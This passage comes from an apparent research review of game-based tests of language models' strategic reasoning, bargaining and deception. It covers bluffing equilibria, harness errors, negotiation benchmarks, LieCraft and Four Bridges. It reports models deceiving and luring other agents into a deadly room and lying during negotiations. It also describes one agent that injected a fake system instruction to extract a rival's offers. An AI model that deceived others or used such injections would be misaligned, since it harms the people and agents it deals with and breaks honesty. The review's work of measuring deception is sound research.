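Testers can also avoid memorised solutions by inventing games or randomising their details. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, used four games, each meant to isolate one part of theory of mind:

- Strategic Claim is a bluffing game that tests reasoning about what the other player believes and will do.
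- In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players exchange messages before each round and have to keep track of whom they can trust. Each does better by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate.
- In Say the Same Thing, two players start from different words and try to arrive at the same word at the same moment, which requires common ground.
- In Text-Dixit, a storyteller gives a clue to one of six surreal scenes and predicts how confident the guesser will be. This tests whether the storyteller can judge what somebody else knows.

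Seven models played one another and copies of themselves. The total was 1,855 games, including those of a sealed-bid auction, which served as a control and does not require players to model their opponent.

In each round of Strategic Claim, each player receives a secret value from 1 to 6 and claims a value at least that high. At the same time, each player sets a threshold and automatically challenges the opponent's claim if it reaches that threshold. A player who sets a threshold of 7 never challenges. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 points, and the bluffer loses 4. A player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 points, and the accused gains 2.

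Let *p* be the probability that a claim is a bluff. A challenge then gains, on average,

4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2,

which is zero when *p* is 1/3. If bluffs were more common than that, everyone should challenge, and if they were rarer, nobody should. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, players keep the figure at exactly 1/3. A player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4 with equal probability, and everyone else is honest. A claim of 6 therefore comes from a real 6 with probability 1/6 and from a bluffing 1 with probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. The chance that it is a bluff is

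(1/12) / (1/12 + 1/6) = 1/3.

The same sum gives 1/3 for claims of 3, 4 and 5.

Bluffers must also have no reason to change their claims, which depends on how often other players challenge. In equilibrium, players choose thresholds of 4, 5 and 6 with probability 3/16 each, and 7 with probability 7/16. All claims from 3 to 6 are equally common, so the average results for a bluffer are as follows.

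| Claim | Points from comparing claims | Chance of a challenge | Bluffer's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 3/16 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 6/16 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 2.50 | 9/16 | 0.25 |

At equilibrium, bigger bluffs win more comparisons but are challenged more often, which exactly cancels the gain. A player who honestly claims a 1 or a 2 earns nothing, because the opponent always claims more, so players with those values always bluff. Pechon-Elkins and Chun measured how often models bluffed with values of 1, 2 or 3. The equilibrium bluffing rate is 2/3 for these values and 1/3 over all six values.

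### Blank replies recorded as moves

Much of the paper corrects a version that Pechon-Elkins and Chun released earlier in 2026. In that version, they calculated that players with low values should bluff 34% of the time and reported that the models came within 4% of this target. But the payoffs in their calculation differed from those in the game the models played.

The models had not really approached a 34% bluff rate either. The harness limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, and Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5-mini often used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The harness then entered a claim of 1, which can never be a bluff, and a threshold of 5. It did this for 99.5% of Kimi K2 Thinking's moves in Strategic Claim and 86% of GPT-5-mini's. By the last two rounds, these entries had lowered the average bluff rate to 34%, compared with 52% among real replies.

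In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the harness counted a blank reply as defection. Blank replies accounted for 78% of Kimi K2's moves, but the first version had described the model as timing its defections strategically. In the auction, the harness replaced each unusable reply with a bid of half the item's value to the player, which happens to be the equilibrium bid. Kimi K2 therefore appeared to bid almost perfectly, although only about one in nine of its replies was usable.

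The blank replies also distorted the ratings of the models that had answered. Easy wins over silent opponents raised their ratings in Strategic Claim by 43 to 176 points, and the false defections lowered their ratings in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 116 to 144 points. The first version had reported a correlation of −0.95 between ratings in Text-Dixit and Strategic Claim, which would suggest that models that understood others well were worse at outwitting them. After Pechon-Elkins and Chun removed the invalid moves, only four models had ratings in both games, too few to show whether this is true. Say the Same Thing cannot rank the models because both players always receive the same score.

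Pechon-Elkins and Chun found these errors by comparing the recorded moves with the raw replies. The same check would be just as useful for a Diplomacy tournament.

### Bluffing as a habit

Five models gave enough real answers to analyse. The table lists how often each bluffed with a value of 1, 2 or 3, and a fitted parameter, λ, explained in the next part.

| Model | Bluff rate | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|
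| GPT-4o-mini | 0.109 | 1.11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.291 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.630 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.711 | 0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.732 | 0.53 |

Three of the models bluffed at close to the equilibrium rate of 2/3, but not with the right values. In equilibrium, a player always bluffs with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3. Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tried to predict each model's choices in games they had set aside. A single bluff rate for each model, regardless of the value it held, predicted these choices at least as well as any of the predictions from game theory. The models seem to have had a general tendency to bluff, which they barely adjusted to their situation in the way the theory requires.

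For one model, this inclination depended heavily on the wording of the rules. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had two models play copies of themselves under three descriptions of the game with the same payoffs, for ten games each. GPT-4o-mini bluffed with 8% of its low values under the original description, 67% under a formal one and 65% under a bare statement of the payoffs. Claude Haiku stayed at 58% or 59% throughout. (The first version had reported that both models stopped bluffing entirely under the new descriptions, because the analysis program had recorded missing data as zero.)

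It is unclear what changed GPT-4o-mini's behaviour. Only the original description used the word "bluff", and it included an example of one. The others also displayed the range of permitted claims again each round, which may have drawn attention to the higher ones. An evaluator who used only the original wording would have concluded that GPT-4o-mini hardly ever bluffs. The 8% measured its propensity to bluff under one set of instructions and was a very poor guide to its capability.

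### Quantal response equilibrium

Real players make mistakes, so an exact equilibrium often fits their choices badly. In 1995, the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. In its most common form, the probability that a player chooses action *a* is

P(a) = exp(λ·U(a)) / Σ_b exp(λ·U(b)),

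where U(a) is the expected payoff of *a*, given that the other players choose in the same way, and the sum covers every available action *b*. If λ is 0, all actions are equally likely. As λ grows, play approaches an ordinary equilibrium. Suppose that one of two actions is worth 1 point more than the other. A player with a λ of 0.53, the estimate for Claude Haiku, picks the better action 63% of the time. A player with GPT-4o-mini's estimate of 1.11 picks it 75% of the time.

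Researchers estimate λ by finding the value that makes the recorded choices most probable. Pechon-Elkins and Chun advise against treating this value as a score for rationality. It depends on the units of the payoffs, so if every payoff were ten times as large and the choices stayed the same, λ would be a tenth as large. It also depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, because temperature affects the choice of words through the same kind of formula. The expected payoffs depend on the researchers' assumptions about what a player thinks the opponent will do. The estimates for Strategic Claim also still use the mistaken payoffs from the first version.

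The problem is clearest in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For all six models with usable replies, the best-fitting λ was zero, which in the formula means choosing each action with equal probability. Yet these models cooperated in 85% to 99.5% of rounds. The assumed payoffs probably favoured defection most of the time, and a λ of zero or more cannot represent a steady preference for the action with the lower payoff.

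Jia and colleagues (2025) fitted a related model to the choices of 22 language models in 13 one-shot games and found that the language models followed different patterns. Pechon-Elkins and Chun suspect that such patterns may reflect simple differences in propensity, or harness errors, more than different kinds of strategic reasoning. They recommend first checking whether a constant rate predicts a language model's choices just as well.

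### How models do at the bargaining table

Negotiations involve far more talk than these games, but testers can still score them exactly if they decide in advance what every outcome is worth to each side. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapts cases from business-school courses. Each side has private preferences and a private walk-away value, which is what it gets if the talks fail. For example, if a seller would accept anything above $500,000 and a buyer would pay anything below $600,000, they have a surplus of $100,000 to divide. Zhu and colleagues collected more than 25,000 negotiations by 13 models, and 167 sessions that involved people.

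In a negotiation over the price of a property, GPT-5 won 60.3% of the surplus against MBA students who were finishing a negotiation course. The students always played the seller, so the role may explain some of the gap. In a job negotiation with several terms, the students won 53.8% and GPT-5 won 46.2%. The roles were balanced this time, and with 40 sessions the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The students had just received extra coaching for this type of negotiation, while GPT-5 was given additional software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round.

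These results are more useful for judging hazard than any rating of models against each other, because the share of the surplus directly measures how much a negotiator gets its way, and the opponents were trained people. However, the students were playing for course credit and a lottery prize, not for a real house or job.

Zhu and colleagues also used language models to judge how often each model lied to other models. Among the models they highlight, the estimated rates ranged from 11% for Grok 4 to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Lying one standard deviation more than the opponent was associated with getting only 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus. Lying rates also varied with the kind of negotiation. OpenAI's o4-mini lied at a rate of 6.4% when there were several terms to trade and 46.8% when there was only a price, perhaps because claims about costs and rival offers are hard to check.

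Whereas PieArena gives different models the same task and instructions, a competition that MIT researchers held in February 2025 varied the instructions and kept the model the same. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) explains that participants wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and every agent negotiated with every other. They bargained over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports more than 180,000 negotiations by agents from over 40 countries.

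Agents with friendly, sympathetic instructions reached more deals but got less out of them than dominant agents did. An agent called The Art of the Deal, whose instructions called for "ruthless tactics", did badly because others kept walking away. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to put up with rudeness.

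The overall winner, NegoMate, worked out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before it made any offers. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating joint value and the 93rd for claiming value for itself. The best agent at claiming value, Inject+Voss, sent the other agent what looked like a system instruction to list its offers from opening to final, and promised that the list would stay hidden. People would probably recognise the trick, so this agent's results greatly exaggerate how well it could bargain with them.

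Reasoning before each move can also change a model's results greatly. In *The Price of Thought* (2025), Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues had models play copies of themselves with reasoning switched on or off, in English, German and Italian. In one game, the players divided items with private values, like Ann and Ben's books, hat and balls. In another, they rearranged objects on two grids until the grids matched, without seeing each other's grid. In the third, they agreed on what to keep aboard a sinking balloon. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and combined the quality of the result with how often the models completed the game within the rules.

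Reasoning raised GPT-5's average from 61.1 to 92.5, at almost four times the cost, and Claude 4's from 62.6 to 86.6. But a version of Llama 70B trained to reason scored 15.1, compared with 35.7 for the ordinary version. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings genuine strategic adaptation, but much of their test rewards other abilities. The grid game is purely cooperative, and in half of the item-dividing games the players had to maximise their joint total. In English, Claude 4 improved only from 90.1 to 94.4 at dividing items but from 26.2 to 83.8 in the balloon game, whereas GPT-5 improved most at dividing items, from 32.3 to 87.9. Reasoning may have fixed a different weakness in each model, possibly including difficulty following the rules or adding up weights.

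### Modelling the other side, or following habits

A negotiator could reach good deals by working out what the other side wants or by following rules of thumb that usually succeed. Tests on NegotiationArena, a 2024 platform, gave early signs that models follow rules of thumb. The platform includes trades, price negotiations and ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Opening figures swayed the models, and a show of desperation or aggression could change the result.

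*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether models learn what their partners want. Models from two families negotiated 160 times over five contract terms, with hidden points for each outcome. On one term, both sides wanted the same thing. There were only 3,125 possible contracts, so a computer could find every efficient deal, meaning one where neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

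The models reached a deal in 96.2% of negotiations, but only 0.7% of the deals were efficient, and 76.6% missed the best outcome on the term where both sides wanted the same thing. A contract picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have done about as well on both measures. The models lost 20.5% of the available joint value, slightly less than the 24.1% lost with a random acceptable contract. Allowing the models to misrepresent their priorities made little difference, so deception was not the main cause of the poor deals.

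When Li and colleagues asked the models to name their partner's top priority, the models were right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The models may have succeeded partly by assuming that their partner shared their priorities. Li and colleagues gave finished transcripts to a model that had not taken part in the negotiations, and assigned it preferences. From the same transcripts, it identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its preferences matched the negotiator's, and 51.6% of the time when they were reversed.

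In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery and warranty. In some conditions, the prompt gave one or both sides a ranked list of the other's preferences, which removed the need to guess them. Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 negotiations in each condition and scored deals from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the ideal contract).

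When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average result rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The 95% interval for the seller's change runs from about −0.10 to 0.01, so the loss could be due to chance, but a gain above about 0.01 is unlikely. The model had understood the list, because its written reasoning described the buyer's priorities correctly, but it tended to concede what the buyer wanted without asking for much in return. The final price was much more closely related to the first price named than to how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues also required both sides to pair each concession with a demand. Among fully informed agents, this did not make the deals more efficient, and the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

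These sellers may have lacked the skill to use their knowledge, or they may have behaved like the helpful assistants their developers trained them to be. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Only the first would be reassuring, because a different prompt or further training might remove the helpfulness.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies supply contracts in which the buyer privately knows whether its demand is high or low. The agents showed signs of both habit and strategy. Talks took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Sellers who moved first proposed an average of 60.5 units, almost exactly the average expected demand of 60, when they should have offered a choice of contracts that would lead buyers to reveal their type. But some buyers reasoned strategically. High-demand buyers tried to pass for low-demand buyers at an average rate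 of 13.8%, presumably to get better terms, while low-demand buyers tried to pass for high-demand buyers at a rate of only 1.3%.

Understanding the other side does seem to help when training or added software makes the model use that understanding. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) added a statistical model that updates its estimate of each party's preferences during the talks, and more negotiations ended with everyone in agreement. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model negotiated better after it was trained to infer the other side's preferences and predict its next move. The preference-tracking and planning software in PieArena moved Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 from twelfth to seventh place in negotiations over several terms.

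The same software made no detectable difference to GPT-5's joint results, perhaps because GPT-5 already does something similar. Without the software, two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96% of the possible joint surplus in a job negotiation, compared with 87% for pairs of students and 80% for two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. It is hard to get that close to the maximum without learning what the other side values, although two copies could do it simply by answering each other's questions honestly. So habit explains most of the deals in Li and colleagues' and Cosentino and colleagues' experiments, while GPT-5 probably relied more on understanding its partner. Giving GPT-5 a rival's list of priorities, as Cosentino and colleagues did with Qwen, would test whether it can also use that understanding to get a larger share for itself.

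## Experiments that change the story, the incentives or what players know

Rewording the rules of a bluffing game made GPT-4o-mini bluff about eight times as often, although the payoffs stayed the same. Several research groups have run experiments that keep a game's mechanics but retell it as a decision about hospital patients or insurance claims, or that keep the story and change one incentive or one thing the players know. If a model behaves the same way in every version, its score probably reflects something more general than the game; otherwise, the score depends at least partly on the setting.

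Consistency is not always a good sign. A model may behave consistently because its choices don't depend on the game at all, and a good player ought to respond when the incentives change.

### Same payoffs, different story

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, measure consistency on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a model chooses each action at the same rate under every description of a game. They applied this measure to an older experiment, estimating the results from its published charts. GPT-4 never cooperated in 300 Prisoner's Dilemmas set in a business meeting, but cooperated in about 296 of 300 set in a conversation between friends, which gives a score of about 0.05. GPT-3.5 was more consistent, but only because it rarely cooperated in either setting.

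Newer models also respond to the story, some much more than others. For *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,535 high-stakes dilemmas, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival decides the same. When models read only the story, both sides cooperated in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. When they saw only the payoffs, they made the self-interested equilibrium choice about 91% of the time. Adding the payoffs to the story lowered the GPT-5 family's rate of socially best outcomes by 15 to 30 percentage points, but hardly affected Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o.

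These shifts don't necessarily show poor strategy. If a model gives weight to the welfare of the people in the story, it has a reason to cooperate that the payoffs don't include.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) offers a partial counterexample. It compares a game in which players contribute to a shared fund with a version that presents the game as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B contributed about 94% of its tokens in both. The paper concludes that the story did not significantly change the models' core behaviour, but the share of free riders among o1-mini agents fell from 69.3% to 45.7%.

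### One hidden-role game in ten settings

Olson and colleagues designed LieCraft to test whether deception depends on the setting. Five players attempt three missions. Before each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector, and the defectors learn what everyone chose. The players then pass round a hand of cards, each secretly playing one, and discuss the results. Cooperators earn points for helpful cards and for catching a defector. Defectors earn a bonus if they play enough harmful cards and the cooperators catch no defectors. Even when all five players cooperate and play perfectly, luck alone would sabotage about 9% of missions, so a defector can plausibly blame bad luck.

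All ten settings use the same mechanics but describe defection differently. In the hospital version, defectors secretly favour certain patients, and in the insurance version they deny claims for profit. Twelve models played over 1,000 games in mixed groups, with at least 30 games per model in each setting. The table gives the share of missions in which each of four models chose to defect, and the average for all 12.

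| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Insurance | Hospital | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88% | 17% | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Gemma3-27B | 15% | 85% | 0% | 64% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 87% | 77% | 71% | 78% |
| Average of 12 models | 40% | 46% | 14% | 27% | 25% |

Gemini defected in most missions whatever the setting, so its score reflects a general tendency, at least within this game. Gemma3-27B's score is hard to interpret without knowing the setting, because it was the second most cooperative of the 12 models in the fantasy version and the least cooperative in the policing version.

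Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models are willing to act unethically. For Claude, the evidence comes almost entirely from the fantasy game and from a criminal setting that reverses the moral roles, since defecting there apparently means helping the police.

LieCraft also measures how well models deceive and how accurately they accuse. Claude was the most successful defector, winning nearly half the games in which it defected, and Gemini was the most accurate accuser. But Claude defected in only 5% of missions, which would be about 50 missions if it played the minimum number of games. Nearly all of these defections were in the fantasy and criminal settings, so its skill at deception in a hospital or a bank is unknown.

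Across the 12 models, better accusers were also better defectors. Mirakhor found the opposite in Among Us, but those games were played between copies of the same model, which distorts the comparison. LieCraft largely avoids this problem by using mixed groups of models.

Olson and colleagues also varied the incentives for the eight open models. Multiplying every reward by ten made little difference to how often most of them defected, but multiplying only the reward for catching a defector sometimes made a large difference. A sensible player would respond in the same way, because only the second change affects which role is more rewarding. By contrast, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that five other models changed how often they cooperated in a repeated game when all the payoffs grew or shrank together.

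### Four Bridges: deception without a deceptive role

In LieCraft, the rules offer every player a deceptive role. Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, describe a game with no such role. Four agents stand on a platform in a Minecraft world, surrounded by four rooms that look identical. Three contain food and one is the "death room". One agent, the informed agent, learns which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. The agents talk for 35 seconds and then have another 35 seconds to commit to a room, with no way to change their minds. The scores are as follows:

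- An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points.
- Two agents sharing a food room get 1 point each.
- Three or more agents in one food room get nothing.
- An agent in the death room, or one that never commits, loses 1 point.

If the informed agent says nothing and everyone takes a different room, it scores 2 and the others average 1. If it reveals the death room and the four agents spread over the three safe rooms, each can expect 1.5. On average, keeping the secret raises the informed agent's score by half a point and lowers each of the other three agents' scores by the same amount.

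Eight models each played the informed agent in 49 runs against the same mix of opponents. Three other models labelled the messages, and fixed rules used those labels to assign each run a category. On a sample of 24 of the 392 runs, human annotators agreed with the category 85% of the time on average.

Casey and colleagues counted 73% of runs as deceptive. Their broad definition includes withholding, in which the informed agent stays silent or goes along with a plan that sends somebody else to the death room. Under a narrower definition that excludes withholding, the total falls to 42%.

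| Informed agent | Deceptive runs | Deceptive runs excluding withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 82% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | 6% |

Most of the remaining cases are lures, in which the informed agent suggests the death room to someone else. In one run, Claude Opus 5 claimed a safe room for itself and proposed a split that sent another player to the death room. It had written privately that whoever went there would die, but that this was not its problem. Afterwards it told the victim, "Tough luck on the draw". Only one run fell into the category for false statements about a room or about what the agent knew.

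A score based on results would have shown almost none of this. The informed agent got a food room to itself in 91% of runs, and it did about as well when it was honest as when it was deceptive. Its honesty didn't help the other agents much either. At least one of them entered the death room in 81% of the runs in which the informed agent named it, compared with 95% of the other runs. Many agents doubted the warnings, and those who expressed doubt entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those who didn't.

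### What the other players know

Casey and colleagues then repeated the experiment, except that they told all the agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying which one. The deception rate fell sharply in six of the eight models, although GPT-5.6 Terra's, one of the six, was already low. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90% to zero and Claude Opus 5's from 100% to 18%. The other agents also believed the warnings, and someone entered the death room in only one of the 229 runs in which the informed agent was honest.

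Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 continued to deceive. The number of runs classified under false statements rose from one to 42, including 28 by Grok. In nearly all of the 42, the informed agent denied having the information. Casey and colleagues suspect that the other agents' questions caused the change, because an agent asked a direct question has to tell the truth or lie.

In another version, they told the informed agent that the death room would permanently eliminate anyone who entered. This lowered Claude Opus 5's rate to 76%, but no other model's rate moved by more than ten percentage points. The models' choices seem to have depended more on what the other agents knew than on what would happen to those agents. But the penalty for the death room was still only 1 point, so a model choosing only by score had no reason to act on the new warning.

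The models' new honesty is only partly reassuring, because silence is less useful once others know there is a secret, so a purely self-interested player might also decide to talk. More information can also make behaviour worse. Cobben and colleagues tested six models on Chicken, where each side gains by standing firm if the other gives way, but both suffer badly if neither gives way. Mutual disasters rose from 6% of games to 26% when the players could exchange messages, and to 38% when they could make binding agreements. This happened because models often stood firm once they expected the other side to yield.

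### Honesty methods that carry over

If deception in different settings comes from a shared tendency, a method that reduces it in one setting should reduce it in others. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found such a method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave models 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and a user asked about it. They compared the model's internal activity during honest and evasive answers and found a direction that separated the two. They could then push the activity towards the honest side whenever it moved away from it.

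In Llama 3.3 70B, this raised the honesty score on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their beliefs under pressure, from 53.6% to 81.2%. When it was applied only to the impostors in Among Us, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95%.

Casey and colleagues tried the method in Four Bridges on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B. Without it, the model behaved deceptively in 86% of runs. As they applied it more strongly, the rate fell to 67%, 35%, 4% and then zero. CATCH, a training method that also came from work on the self-report scenarios, lowered the rate to 6%.

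This is better evidence of a shared tendency than a correlation between scores would be, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its behaviour changed in several settings. But some of the effect may come from weaker play. In Among Us, a gentler form of steering that better preserved Llama's general abilities raised the crewmates' win rate only to 80%. The steering may also make a model volunteer whatever it knows, which would end deception in all these games even if the steering didn't target a tendency to deceive. Casey and colleagues also tested only one model, with two methods that used the same data.

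### Broken promises in six games

A shared tendency can still appear very differently from game to game. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six standard games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent privately planned its move, publicly announced a move, and then chose what to do. The announcements were not binding.

GPT-5.2 broke its word 15% of the time in one game and 97% in another. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10% to 99% across games, and Claude Opus 4.6's ranged from zero to 62%.

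In one of the games, a player can break an announcement without hurting anyone. Five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, and a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Switching to the expensive dish adds 5 points of enjoyment but only 1.2 to a diner's share of the bill, so each diner gains by switching, whatever the others do. But if all five order the expensive dish, each ends up with 2 points, compared with 3 if all order the cheap one.

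GPT-5.2 agents typically announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, earning 2 points each. Llama agents broke their word just as often, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, earning almost 3. Counting broken announcements doesn't distinguish selfish deception from harmless inconsistency.

Experience also changed the results. In the dining game, all the Claude agents broke their word in the first round, but only 6% did in the second. The agents kept ordering the expensive dish but usually admitted it, so they had not become more cooperative. A one-round test would have put Claude's rate of broken promises at 100%, compared with an average of 27% over ten rounds.

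Scores also depended on which models played together. When one Llama agent played with four Claude agents and announced first, it averaged 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama seems to have treated the Claude agents' announcements as commitments.

### Whether lying in a game is role-play

A model that lies in a game may only be playing a part. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) raises this problem for tests such as MASK, because a prompt that pushes a model to lie may work as an instruction to portray a dishonest character, without the model intending to make anyone believe something false. Olson and colleagues make the related point that games create a "magic circle" where ordinary social rules do not apply.

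The designs in this section answer part of the objection. LieCraft lets players choose whether to deceive, and neither Four Bridges nor the experiments by Shi and colleagues assign a deceptive role. GPT-5.6 Terra named the death room in 78% of its runs, while Claude Opus 5 lured others into it under the same instructions, so the prompt cannot have dictated the deception.

The prompts may still have encouraged agents to withhold information or break their announcements. Four Bridges told every agent to maximise its score and marked its message to the informed agent as private. Claude Sonnet 5 once wrote that revealing what it knew might be "against rules", although no rule forbade it, so some agents may have withheld information because they misunderstood the rules. Shi and colleagues asked agents separately what they planned to do and what they planned to say, which may have suggested to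 the agents that the two could differ. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the private plan already described the deviation more than 90% of the time, but being asked for a plan may have prompted some of that planning.

Changing a game's story gives some idea of how much the game-like setting matters. Claude 3.7 and Qwen2.5 defected far more in LieCraft's fantasy version than in most of the others, as the objection predicts. Gemma3-27B did the reverse, and the 12 models on average defected slightly more in the finance version than in the fantasy one. But all ten versions had cards, points and explicit rules, so none removed the game-like setting entirely. In Cobben and colleagues' dilemmas, ten models wrote that they suspected a test and adapted to it in only 0.34% of samples, though a model could suspect a test without mentioning it.

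Casey and colleagues accept that a model may take harm less seriously in a game, but they point out that deployed agents also have goals and private information. Their results are good evidence of what these models tend to do when given a secret and a score to maximise, but weak evidence of how often they would mislead a colleague.

### Propensity and capability

The role-play objection matters much less for capability, since a lie told in character still takes skill. But Four Bridges reveals little about how well models deceive, because the uninformed agents had no reason to suspect a secret and the informed agent usually got a room to itself anyway. LieCraft is more useful here, since its defectors face opponents who are looking for them. Olson and colleagues also tested versions of the open models that they had modified to remove the tendency to refuse requests. The modified Gemma and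 DeepSeek models defected much more often. The modified models were generally worse at winning, perhaps because the change also damaged other abilities, so a developer who looked only at wins could have thought they were safer.

A system that scores low in one version of a game may still have the skill being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol never deceived the other players when they knew that someone had the secret, but it deceived them in 90% of runs when they didn't know. Testers who want to check that a system lacks a skill should therefore look at its best performance across all versions. To estimate what it tends to do, they need results from many versions and some idea of how often real situations resemble each one.

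A model that scores high for honesty can still be competent at deception. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models' scores on MASK, an honesty benchmark, with their win rates as impostors in a Minecraft version of Among Us. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high MASK scores, but won about as often as the average model when the game required them to deceive.

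## How game scores correlate with each other and with separate tests

Researchers can check a game score against a separate measure, for example by comparing models' win rates as impostors with their honesty scores. They have made similar comparisons across dozens of games and tests, and the three views of game scores lead to different predictions about the results. If games measure strategic skills, models' game ratings should correlate with their scores on separate tests of those skills, and more strongly than with their scores on tests of general knowledge. If several games depend on a single strategic ability, a model that does well in one should do well in the others. Sceptics expect scores to correlate across games only because some models are better at everything.

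People who defend using whole games as tests believe that games also measure how well a model combines its skills, so they can accept an imperfect correlation between game ratings and separate tests of those skills. But a rating unrelated to any of the component skills would be hard to defend.

Differences in general ability make these predictions difficult to check, because the largest models in a pool tend to score higher on almost everything, from Werewolf to chemistry exams. The correlation between Diplomacy scores and Chatbot Arena ratings has the same problem.

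### Twenty-two games and ten models

*SocialGym* makes it possible to compare both kinds of correlation, because its ten models played the same 22 games and also have scores on six separate tests. The models range from Qwen3-1.7B, which is tiny, to GPT-5-mini, and all of them are well behind the leading models of late 2026. They played 4,588 games in total, always against other models and never against copies of themselves. Eighteen of the games are competitive enough to produce Elo-style ratings, and they fall into five families:

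- Normal-form games are simple repeated choices, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- Economic games involve dividing or trading resources.
- Bluffing games, such as Liar's Dice, have hidden cards or dice but no secret teams.
- Hidden-role games include Werewolf and five others.
- Social strategy games, such as one based on the television show *Survivor*, depend on alliances and have no hidden information.

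The table gives the correlations between three game families and four of the separate tests. MMLU-Pro and GPQA test general knowledge and reasoning. ToMBench and FANToM use multiple-choice questions about what the people in a story or conversation know and believe.

| Game ratings | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | ToMBench | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Normal-form | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
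| Economic | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.41 |

Ratings in hidden-role games correlated strongly with scores on theory-of-mind tests, as expected if these games require players to work out what others believe. But they correlated almost as strongly with scores on general-knowledge tests.

These are rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the correlation is

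1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

For hidden-role ratings and ToMBench, the squared rank differences add up to 16, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 96/990, or 0.90. For hidden-role ratings and MMLU-Pro, they add up to 32, which gives 0.81. Two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-4B, account for 13 of the 16 points between the two sums. Each ranks three places higher on MMLU-Pro than in the hidden-role games. Without these two models, there would be very little evidence that hidden-role games are more closely related to theory of mind than to general knowledge.

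### How much ten models can show

To get an approximate interval for a correlation *r*, statisticians first transform it into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For ten models, that is 0.378. A correlation of 0.81 becomes 1.13, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 1.87. Converting these limits back gives an interval of 0.37 to 0.95 for the correlation. The interval around 0.90 runs from 0.62 to 0.98.

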